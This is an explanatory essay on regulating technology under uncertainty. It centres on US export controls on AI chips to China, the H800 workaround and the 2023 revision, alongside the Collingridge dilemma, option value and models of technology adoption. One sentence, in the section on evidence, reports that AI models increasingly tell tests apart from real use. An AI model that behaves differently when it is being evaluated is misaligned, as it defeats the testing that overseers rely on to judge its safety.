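# Making Policy Under Technical Uncertainty: Acting Early and Adjusting Rules as a Technology Becomes Known

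## Why rules for new technology are written before the facts are settled

Policymaking under technical uncertainty means making binding rules for a technology that regulators do not yet understand well. Governments face this problem whenever a technology develops faster than the evidence about it. They can regulate early on thin evidence, wait, or start with a provisional rule and adjust it as they learn. In one large recent case, the United States began controlling sales of artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China in October 2022 and was still rewriting the rules in November 2026.

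On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Department of Commerce agency that writes and enforces export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2022) gives the purpose as limiting China's ability to obtain such chips, or to develop AI and supercomputers further, for uses contrary to US security and foreign policy interests. The uses BIS named include designing nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, making military decisions faster, signals intelligence and the surveillance of citizens. Three weeks earlier, the president's national security adviser had explained the thinking behind the rule. He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but in advanced logic and memory chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as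 possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

The aim was clear enough, but an exporter cannot look up "contribution to military modernisation" on a data sheet, so BIS had to name features of a chip. It chose how fast the chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained the choice that month in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Officials wanted to restrict the chips that companies link together in data centres to train and run large AI models, but not the chips in video game consoles that do as much calculation. The choice was reasonable given how AI worked in 2022, but its success also depended on how AI would work later. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the rules came out.

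The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) left itself some room to revise its chip limits by issuing them as an interim final rule, a type of US regulation that takes effect first and goes out for public comment afterwards. The limits applied from 21 October, according to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), and the public had until 12 December to comment. Among other things, BIS asked whether "a broader or different scope of control is warranted" for the chips it had just restricted. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* records tighter versions in October 2023 and December 2024, and BIS has issued others since.

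### Chips, compute and export controls

A chip is a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon, that carries a network of tiny switches called transistors, often billions. An AI chip is a processor designed for the calculations that AI systems need, such as the H100 from the American company Nvidia. Compute is the amount of calculation available to train an AI system (adjust it on large amounts of data until it performs well) or to run it afterwards, and it depends on the number of chips and their speed.

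An export control is a rule that requires government permission, called a licence, before anyone may send an item to certain countries or users. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS keeps a list of controlled items and grants or refuses licences to export them. Under the 2022 rule, most applications to send advanced chips to China met a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expected to refuse them. CSIS described this licence requirement as a ban in practice. *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a summary in the *American Journal of International Law*, points out that every high-end chip in the world has some connection to US technology, through either design software or factory equipment. BIS used that connection to claim authority over foreign manufacturers as well as American ones.

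Regulators worried about AI might control chips because, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, chips are easier to control than the other things that go into an AI system. Data and algorithms are information, and so is the finished model. Once somebody publishes or steals them, others can copy them at almost no cost. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. A chip is a physical object that only its holder can switch on, and while one user is occupying it, nobody else can use it. Regulators can count chips and look up their speed in the specifications. The large data centres that house them are hard to hide because they need cooling and power on an industrial scale. One estimate put the number of the very largest at about 140 in 2023.

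Few companies can make these chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on a single supplier, the Dutch company ASML, for the lithography machines that print the circuit patterns. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. A government with influence over a few such companies can affect the worldwide supply.

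Chip controls have several weaknesses. An owner can hide a data centre underground, and finding one does not reveal which models run inside it. Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, and some small, specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute. Controls also give buyers a motive to smuggle chips and build substitutes. These weaknesses limit what chip controls can achieve, but they do not make software any easier to control. A harder problem for regulators is deciding which of a chip's several easily measured features matters.

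### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, a researcher at the University of Aston in Britain, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about the harm and be able to change the technology. Collingridge argued that they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes his best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers and governments could easily have altered the car's design and use, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Those harms are now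 well known, but they are very hard to undo.

Technologies become hard to change because other technologies come to depend on them, so changing one means changing many. People come to depend on them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how constituencies form around a technology and obstruct control because they have an interest in its continuing. Delay also weakens export controls, which don't affect goods already shipped. CSIS reported in October 2022 that China, expecting restrictions, had been buying chipmaking equipment far faster than market demand could explain.

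In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage much less with the rest of Collingridge's work, on how to respond to it. His central recommendation was corrigibility, which means preferring decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He also advised keeping several technical options open, so that society does not come to depend on one, and making experts less dogmatic.

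Croy found a gap in Collingridge's argument. Corrigibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and deciding how much to spend on it requires knowing roughly how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said could not be predicted. Croy thinks prediction is a matter of degree and gives the example of the electric car. In 1990 it was arguably a new technology, yet people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. This seems right, and it fits the chip case better than the original dilemma does. Officials in 2022 knew that leading AI systems needed thousands of linked chips and which few companies could make them, but they could not tell how long that way of building AI would last.

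The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures that then become entrenched, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed in the meantime. An earlier edition, as quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), warned more mildly that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", with no mention of harm.

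The evidence dilemma resembles Collingridge's, which concerned technologies that had become hard to change. Bengio and colleagues also worry about policies becoming hard to change, so acting early does not automatically keep options open.

Governments that wait may learn less than they expect. Bengio and colleagues report that the tests developers run before releasing a model do not reliably predict how it behaves in use, that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that companies have commercial reasons to withhold what they know. Because this kind of evidence does not accumulate on its own, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explores public disclosure by developers, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) rejects both waiting for definitive proof and imposing broad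 restrictions on speculative grounds. It recommends that governments act on the best available evidence, state the uncertainties, monitor the results and revise their policies. This is reasonable advice, but it leaves open how good the evidence has to be before a government acts.

### Risk and uncertainty

Why governments write rules for a new technology before the facts are settled depends partly on the kind of ignorance they face. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past records (as with house fires). He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know the odds, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with earlier ones.

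The difference matters because known odds let a regulator calculate whether a control is worthwhile. Suppose a control costs C and would prevent a harm of size H that would otherwise occur with probability p. The control is worth its cost when p × H is greater than C. A hypothetical control that costs $10 billion and prevents a $200 billion harm therefore breaks even at a probability of 5%. A regulator with good records showing 8% should go ahead. But if some experts say 1%, others say 20%, and there are no records to decide between them, the formula gives opposite answers depending on which estimate is used. Collingridge thought that decisions about new technology were usually harder still. He called them decisions under ignorance, in which people cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone assign odds to them.

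Knight made two observations that soften the distinction. Someone facing a single decision will turn an opinion into a rough probability anyway, and for that decision it makes no practical difference whether the number came from statistics or judgement. True uncertainties also show some regularity when grouped by almost any similarity. That regularity is a fair reason to study older controls, such as those on supercomputers or ozone-destroying chemicals, before deciding what to expect from a control on AI chips, although none of those cases supplies real odds.

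### What regulators do not know

A rule like the one of October 2022 involves three separate unknowns, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

Regulators do not know what the technology will do. When ChatGPT appeared, AI systems could not reliably pass professional examinations in law and medicine or write working software from a simple request, but Bengio and colleagues note that the leading ones could three years later. They consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, which is a very wide range for a law to cover. BIS's list of military uses included both established jobs for supercomputers, such as simulating nuclear explosions, and planning and autonomous weapons, for which the value of AI was much more a matter of forecast.

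Regulators also do not know which technical feature produces the effects they care about. They need a proxy, a feature they can measure in place of the effect itself, such as chip speed in place of military usefulness. Sastry and colleagues list calculation speed, the speed of links between chips, memory capacity and memory speed as candidates. The two that BIS chose in 2022 suited a period when developers improved AI mainly by training larger models on more data. Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025, improvement has come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from using more compute when the model runs, so that it can work through intermediate steps before it answers. Larger training runs still help, but memory speed often limits how well a chip runs a large model, and the 2022 rule did not restrict it.

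Policymakers also do not know how the people under a rule will respond. In 2015 the US government stopped Intel from selling its best Xeon processors to a Chinese military university, but the university kept building world-leading supercomputers with them. It got the processors through shell companies, according to CSIS, which helps explain why the 2022 rule covered every buyer in China. Nvidia complied with the 2022 rule by developing the H800, a degraded version of the H100, specifically for the Chinese market, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee. Customers can also rent chips located in another country, which BIS moved to restrict only in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) reports. Research before October 2022 could not have fully settled how people would respond,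 because the responses did not exist until the rule did.

Officials generally start by deciding whether to act now or wait for better evidence. If they act, they choose what to measure and where to set the limit, and they write the rule so that they can change it later. They also estimate how long the rule will take to have an effect, since otherwise they may mistake a slow rule for a failed one. Then they read the results and revise the rule, which often means reconsidering what to measure.

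## Deciding whether to act now or wait for better evidence

A government that waits for better evidence learns more but allows whatever harm happens in the meantime. Whether it should wait depends partly on how large and how likely that harm is, and partly on which mistakes it could correct later. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how the ability to correct mistakes affects this choice, at first with examples from wild land and pollution.

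### Option value

Putting off an irreversible decision has value because better information may arrive before the decision has to be made. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value. Arrow and Fisher (1974) described it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for wilderness that a developer could build on but never restore. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

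*Quasi-option value*, a chapter from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The owner knows roughly what crops would earn, but nobody knows what the forest is worth because it may or may not contain valuable genetic information. A standard cost-benefit study would compare the expected value of clearing the forest now with that of preserving it permanently. But the owner could also leave it standing until more is known, then decide. Quasi-option value is the amount by which the expected value of waiting exceeds that of the better of the two fixed choices.

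The argument works even for an owner who doesn't mind risk, but only if the owner learns something during the delay. As the OECD notes, waiting gains nothing if the ignorance will persist.

Few researchers have measured option value in practice. A 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues, cited by the OECD, found that uncertainty justified preserving more tropical forest in Costa Rica. But the effect mattered considerably less than how the forest was valued, including how its benefits to the rest of the world were counted. This is only one case, but it suggests that option value can tip a close decision, while estimates of harm and cost still matter more.

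### Irreversible harm and irreversible rules

In the forest example only clearing is permanent, so option value always favours holding back. With regulation, both the harm and the rule can be hard to reverse. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, showed that these have opposite effects on when to act. A power company that has to fit its chimneys with scrubbers cannot get the money back if the pollution turns out to matter little, which is a reason to wait. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years even after drastic emission cuts, which is a reason to act sooner than an ordinary cost-benefit study would advise.

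Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger. Pindyck describes a model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution never disperses. If cutting emissions involves no sunk (unrecoverable) costs, faster learning means society should pollute less at the start. If some of the costs are sunk, uncertainty can either raise or lower early emissions.

Pindyck's model illustrates how strong the case for delay can be when the whole cost of a policy is sunk. Without uncertainty, a government would act once the damage from an extra unit of emissions, added up over the future, equalled the cost of preventing it. With uncertainty, the expected damage must reach γ/(γ − 1) times that cost, where γ is a number above 1 that falls as future damage becomes harder to predict. If the discount rate is 4% and damage has no expected trend but a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2, so the expected damage must be twice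 the cost of prevention before the government should commit itself.

Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, cites political inflexibility, along with sunk costs, as a reason policies are hard to reverse. He reports that this economic effect is often larger than the effect of irreversible environmental damage. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the general case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another.

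Chip controls involve both kinds of irreversibility. BIS cannot recall chips that exporters have already shipped. It can lift a control, but that may only partly reverse the effects, because it would not close factories that Chinese companies had built to make replacements for American chips, or win back customers who had switched to Chinese suppliers.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much reversibility matters. A control costs 10 a year and would run for five years. The technology is harmful with probability 0.3, and if harmful, it does 60 of lasting damage in each year without the control. The control prevents all of this damage. After one year, everyone learns whether the technology is harmful. For simplicity, later costs count as much as present ones.

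If the technology proves harmful, the government will run the control for the last four years whether or not it acted in the first. The cost of those four years is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

Suppose first that the government can drop the control. Acting now costs 10. Waiting costs 60 if the technology is harmful and nothing if it is harmless. If the probability of harm is 0.3, the expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 60 = 18, which is more than the cost of acting, so the government should act now.

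Now suppose that the government cannot drop the control, perhaps because the companies it protects would block repeal. If the technology proves harmless (probability 0.7), the government will pay 40 for four more years of an unnecessary rule. Acting now has an expected cost of 10 + 0.7 × 40 = 38. Waiting still costs 18, so the government should wait, even though the harm, its probability and the yearly cost of the control have not changed.

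The break-even probabilities come from setting the cost of acting equal to the cost of waiting, with p as the probability of harm:

- If the government can drop the control, 10 = 60p, so p = 1/6.
- If it cannot, 10 + 40(1 − p) = 60p, which simplifies to 50 = 100p, so p = 1/2.

The government should wait if the probability is below 1/6 and act if it is above 1/2, whether or not it can drop the control. Between those values, the right decision depends on whether it can. At a probability of 0.3, being able to drop the control cuts the government's cost from 18 to 10, so it should accept up to 8 in extra cost for a legal device, such as an expiry date, that makes the rule reversible.

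Whether the damage is permanent matters in the same way. If the government could repair a year's damage afterwards for 20, waiting would have an expected cost of only 0.3 × 20 = 6, and the government would do better to wait even if it could later drop the control.

The example also shows the mistake that Arrow and Fisher warned about. Over five years, a permanent control costs 50, while never controlling the technology has an expected cost of 0.3 × 300 = 90. Someone who compared only those two options would adopt the permanent control. Waiting a year and then controlling the technology only if it is harmful has an expected cost of 30, with 18 from damage and 0.3 × 40 = 12 from later control. The quasi-option value is therefore 50 − 30 = 20.

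These calculations assume that the government learns the truth after one year. The break-even probability for a permanent control falls from 1/2 to 1/3 if learning the truth takes two years, and to 1/4 if it takes three. If nobody learns anything within the five years, it falls to 1/6, the same as for a control that the government can drop. The argument for waiting is strong only when evidence arrives quickly, so a regulator also has to ask where the evidence will come from.

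### Learning by waiting

Some evidence about a technology accumulates over time regardless of how many people use it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that all evidence accumulates this way. In their model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which it does damage in every sector that uses it, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. The damage is greater if the technology has become more capable by then.

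Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has a constant chance of striking at any moment, so each year without a disaster makes it slightly less likely that one is coming. If μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming and λ is its rate of arrival, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) until one strikes.

A sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss. The expected loss is the product of μ, λ, the chance that the sector will be unable to switch back, and the value of what it would then lose. At first, only the sectors with the least potential for damage should switch. Others follow as μ falls, and under reasonable conditions adoption starts slowly and speeds up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

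Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20% probability of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they want to include lesser harms. They assume that if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce its probability from 20% to about 8%, and 40 years would reduce it to about 3%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

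A better technology should spread more slowly, though this seems backwards, because its potential damage grows with its capability. Also, when output is growing fast, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay at the start loses little of it.

Private firms would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax on its use in each sector could correct this. Where governments cannot set such detailed taxes, keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a chosen date can still be better than no regulation.

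The direction of these results is more useful than the timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman say the values that go into the model are hugely uncertain. They also say they made learning independent of use mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption might in practice increase the risks or help people learn about them.

### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that assumption and reaches a different recommendation. He calls the kind of learning in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning" because it doesn't require real-world use. His own model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so nothing is learned if nobody uses it.

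In an example with invented numbers, full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and, if the technology is harmful, also does 40 of damage in each. A government that cannot learn whether the technology is harmful should allow adoption only if the probability of harm, p, is below 10/40, or 25%. A government that learns this from the first period of use, and can reverse adoption, can expect a net benefit at any probability below 40%. It expects 10 − 40p in the first period. In the second, it gets another 10 if the technology proved harmless, and otherwise it stops adoption. The expected total is 10 − 40p + 10(1 − p), or 20 − 50p. With a 30% chance of harm, it expects to lose 2 in the first period and gain 7 in the second.

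The case for an early trial is weaker when adoption is irreversible, because the harm continues after people discover it. The table shows Gans's results for the first period relative to a planner who cannot learn. An optimistic planner would adopt the technology given the current odds, and a pessimistic planner would not.

| How society learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
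|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimist adopts more slowly; pessimist may adopt faster |
| In the lab, as time passes | No change | Optimist adopts more slowly; pessimist makes no change |

A pessimist who learns about a technology by using it may want a limited trial even when adoption is irreversible, because without one the technology would stay unused for lack of evidence.

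Which model fits depends on the harm. Gans thinks lab learning works for products that behave the same way inside and outside the laboratory, citing drugs and building codes, but works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it might also give them new ways to learn, which a short test would miss. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict how AI models behave in use, which supports Gans on this point.

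Learning about a technology's harms by using it means that somebody suffers them first. That may be acceptable for a disappointing teaching tool, but it is a bad way to learn about a weapon or any other technology whose first serious failure could be very large.

A later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), compares ways of regulating two competing versions of a technology when nobody yet knows which is harmful. In most of the scenarios, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting the technology in advance. A company that expects to pay for harm takes that risk into account, but it can still use the technology and improve it. This approach depends on a court being able to identify the company responsible and make it pay, so it would do little about a foreign army that used American chips to design weapons.

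### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn about most technologies both by using them and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two. In each period of the model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot later scale back down. The firm learns both from scaling up and from the passage of time, and one kind of learning can affect the other. For example, a side effect of large-scale use may appear only after some years. The regulator also learns, but never knows more than the firm. The firm is more eager to scale up than society is, either because others bear some of the harm or because the firm would take a large share of the gains.

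Koh and Sanguanmoo derive an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the firm may scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale the technology if it ran it itself, with only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns. The firm pays nothing for scaling up to the cap and may not exceed it.

The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result. The paper's first theorem shows that no scheme of taxes, subsidies or limits can guarantee society a better result than the adaptive speed limit does. The proof starts from the possibility that the firm knows nothing extra, in which case the regulator can do no better than follow its own preferred path. If the firm does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. Because the firm is keener than society to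 move fast, a slower pace that suits the firm is at least as good for society as moving at the cap.

The second theorem shows that if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that has the same guarantee and that the regulator would never later have reason to replace. A firm that expects the regulator to change the rule may speed up or slow down to influence the new one, so a policy that the regulator will want to keep is harder to manipulate.

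An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), helps explain why a fixed quota can work better than a tax. It describes a firm that becomes slightly more confident each time it scales up and sees no disaster. The firm stays just hopeful enough to continue, even though stopping would be better for society given the same belief. Under a simple tax, the firm may keep going, with no limit to how badly this can turn out, whereas a fixed quota stops it. This danger is greatest for harms that arrive with little warning, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology.

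Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit should be, who should decide it, or how anyone would monitor and enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, partly because people learned a great deal about the benefits and dangers from further scaling.

The model has one regulator and one firm, so it leaves out competition between states, which could change the answer. If another country continues to scale up the technology, a cap at home may delay the benefits without preventing the harm, although the regulator might learn from what happens abroad. Chip controls fit the model even less well, because BIS is trying to slow developers in another country. It cannot order them to stay below a cap, and they have good reason to look for other sources of compute. The theorems therefore don't show that chip controls are a good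 policy, but they do support the narrower idea that a regulator should set a limit using what it knows now and move it when that knowledge changes.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how much evidence governments should have before they regulate AI. In February, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell warned in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that high standards of evidence can delay rules that society needs. In July, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 19 co-authors argued that AI policy should rest on scientific understanding and systematic analysis. Casper and colleagues cite an earlier version of the Bommasani group's proposal, as well as an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz titled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

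Deciding when to act is hard partly because fields disagree about what counts as evidence. Bommasani and co-authors point out that health policy generally relies on randomised trials and observational data, while economic policy also accepts theory and forecasts. The choice of standard matters for AI because the evidence is uneven. Following an earlier international review of AI safety, they list scams, sexual images made without consent, biased systems and privacy violations among the harms already happening. The evidence is only partial for AI-assisted biological attacks, large effects on employment and loss of control over AI systems, and experts make very different predictions about them.

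A government that insisted on documented harm would regulate only the harms in the first group, even though some of the others could be much larger. Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. Bommasani and co-authors also acknowledge that tobacco companies used inconclusive studies to play up uncertainty about smoking, and that fossil fuel companies misled the public about climate change even though their own reports had predicted severe harm.

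The two groups also agree that governments should adopt rules that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues want the first aim of AI regulation to be finding, studying and debating the risks. Bommasani and co-authors say policymakers should not remain idle while evidence is scarce. To get more, they want outside experts to test models before release and disclose the conditions of the tests, including who paid and whether the testers were free to publish bad results. They also want companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and governments to track harms after release.

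They also want legal protection for independent researchers. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers often must bypass its safeguards. This breaks the company's terms of service and can get them banned or sued. In May 2024, 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for such protection.

The groups differ more over how to handle serious risks when the evidence is still poor. Bommasani and co-authors prioritize measures that already have good support, such as making software more secure, which would help against ordinary hackers even if AI added little to the threat. They also want regulators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Casper and colleagues worry more about what happens if governments require strong evidence before acting at all.

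A standard of evidence is in effect a minimum value of p, and a government that acts only when harm is more likely than not has set that minimum at 1/2. In the worked example, this is the right standard for a permanent control when the truth will come out within a year, but it is three times too high for a control that the government can drop. Casper and colleagues are therefore right to object to one high standard for every rule, though demanding strong evidence makes more sense when a rule is expensive and hard to reverse. Governments also have reason to accept weaker evidence when the harm would be permanent or when they would learn slowly.

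The example also shows why rules that produce evidence appeal to both groups. Suppose it would normally take two years to learn whether the technology is harmful, but a reporting rule cuts this to one. A government that has chosen to wait can then avoid a second year of damage if the technology is harmful. This saves 60 in damage minus 10 for that year's control, so with a 0.3 probability of harm, the rule is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15. A government that has already imposed a control it can drop avoids an unnecessary second year of control if the technology is harmless, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. Both governments should therefore want the rule if it costs less than 7.

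Reporting rules work best on companies that a government can inspect and penalise. American officials would learn a good deal from them about AI developers in California, but much less about how the Chinese military uses its chips. For chip controls, more of the evidence has to come from trade records, intelligence and the performance of Chinese AI systems, and that evidence may not improve quickly if officials wait.

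Bommasani and co-authors also recommend "if-then" protocols, which fix in advance how policy will respond to particular evidence. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does. To write such a protocol, they first have to agree on what to measure.

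## Choosing what to measure and where to set the limit

Officials can rarely measure a danger directly, so they measure a proxy and set a threshold, the value at which the rule begins to apply. BIS has had to revise both.

### What makes a good proxy

A good proxy passes four tests:

- It tracks the concern, so products that score higher are more dangerous in the way the government has in mind.
- Sellers and officials can measure it before a sale, when they have to decide whether the product needs a licence.
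- It is hard to design around, because a manufacturer cannot lower the score without making the product less dangerous.
- It ages slowly, so a threshold set this year still separates the right products a few years later.

From 1696, England taxed houses by their number of windows, a rough measure of the owner's wealth. Collectors could count windows from the street, but owners could lower their tax by bricking windows up, even though their wealth hadn't changed.

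No feature of an AI chip passes all four tests. Manufacturers print a chip's calculation speed on its data sheet, and that speed matters a great deal for training large models. But buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, and gaming chips also calculate quickly. The speed of a chip's links to other chips separates data-centre chips from gaming chips much better, since a gaming chip usually works alone, but a manufacturer can slow the links without changing the rest of the chip. Memory speed is a good guide to how well a chip runs a large model but a poorer guide to how well it trains one. Officials could also ask what a chip is for, which is closer to the real concern, but the answer is a matter of judgement and sellers can influence it through their marketing.

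These features fail as measures partly because a chip's value for AI depends on several of them working together, so a manufacturer can reduce the one that the rule measures and keep the others. The government also worries about how a buyer uses the chip, and the same H100 can help design a missile or a medicine.

Even calculation speed is hard for chip factories to measure. Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, point out that contract factories cannot work out a chip's speed from the design files customers send them, so they rely mainly on what the customer tells them. In 2023 BIS gave the factories a cruder test. They must investigate further if a design has more than 50 billion transistors and includes high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. The transistor threshold seems well chosen for its date, since the H100 has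 80 billion transistors and its predecessor, the A100, has about 54 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*.

### The 2022 limits and the H800

The October 2022 rule used calculation speed and link speed, and a chip had to reach both limits before the rule applied. The text from the Bureau of Industry and Security set them as follows:

- The number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, is 4,800 or more.
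- The chip can exchange 600 gigabytes per second or more with other chips, not counting its memory.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers a chip works with. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying operations per second by bit length puts these speeds on one scale. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip works with several lengths, its highest score counts.

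The A100 is almost exactly at both limits. It scores 4,992 for speed and exchanges 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, so BIS may well have based the limits on it. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, which kept gaming chips out, as officials had intended. But a manufacturer could also escape the rule by getting below just one limit, and would naturally reduce whichever feature was easier to give up.

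Nvidia chose to slow the links between chips, from 900 gigabytes per second on the H100 to 400 on the H800, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* gives 300 for the H800, but DeepSeek's figure is probably more reliable because the company was using the chips. The rule counted all of a chip's connections, including the one to its server, but not those to memory. The H100's server connection carries 128 gigabytes per second. If the H800's is the same, its total is 528, which is still under the limit of 600.

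Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for precise physical simulations, but this did not change the chip's score. The H100 does 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which gives a score of only 4,288. Its speed on the short numbers that AI systems use gives a score more than three times as high, and the H800 kept that speed. The H800's slower links were a nuisance, but DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on H800s, reduced the problem by dividing the work differently and adding network cards.

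The CSIS analysis mentions another way around the link limit, which was to sell chips whose speeds buyers could raise later. This is less convincing because the 2022 text also covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia did not need this workaround, since it could comply openly and still sell a chip that was very good for training.

Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues on compute, described the mistake on 13 June 2025 in an interview with TBPN, a daily technology talk show. He said that the limits had allowed Nvidia to design a chip "basically as good as the other chips", and that the government "took them a damn year to fix it". He added, "I can confidently say they knew a month later they should do better". Heim did not say how he knew this or cite any document, so the one-month claim rests on his word. The year's delay is on record, since BIS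 released the replacement limits on 17 October 2023. They took effect a month later.

Heim thought the specifications alone could reveal the flaw, even to someone who had never trained a large model. When one of the hosts suggested asking companies which features to restrict, he replied that Nvidia doesn't answer such questions. BIS did consult its technical advisory committees, through which it hears from industry, before issuing the 2022 rule, but a company that has noticed a gap in a rule has little reason to point it out.

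### The October 2023 repair

A year of study persuaded the Bureau of Industry and Security that some chips outside its limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link test and gave the speed score a new name, total processing performance (TPP), with a more exact formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and the computation in AI models consists largely of such steps. The chip industry counts each step as two operations, so the formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. Companies had told BIS that the 2022 text allowed several ways to do the calculation, and BIS agreed.

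BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is, since better designs and factories fit more calculation into the same space and usually use less energy. But density is harder to look up than speed. CSET checked more than 100 chips and could not find the area of some.

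The density test was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. Eight hypothetical new chips, each with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 200 square millimetres, would match the calculating speed of an H100, yet each would be far below the 4,800 limit. BIS could have lowered the speed limit to 1,600 for all chips, but CSET notes that this would have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. Nvidia's V100 from 2017, for example, also has a TPP of about 2,000, but its area is 815 square millimetres. Its density is therefore about 2.5, compared with 10 for the hypothetical chip, so the new rule restricts the hypothetical chip but not the V100.

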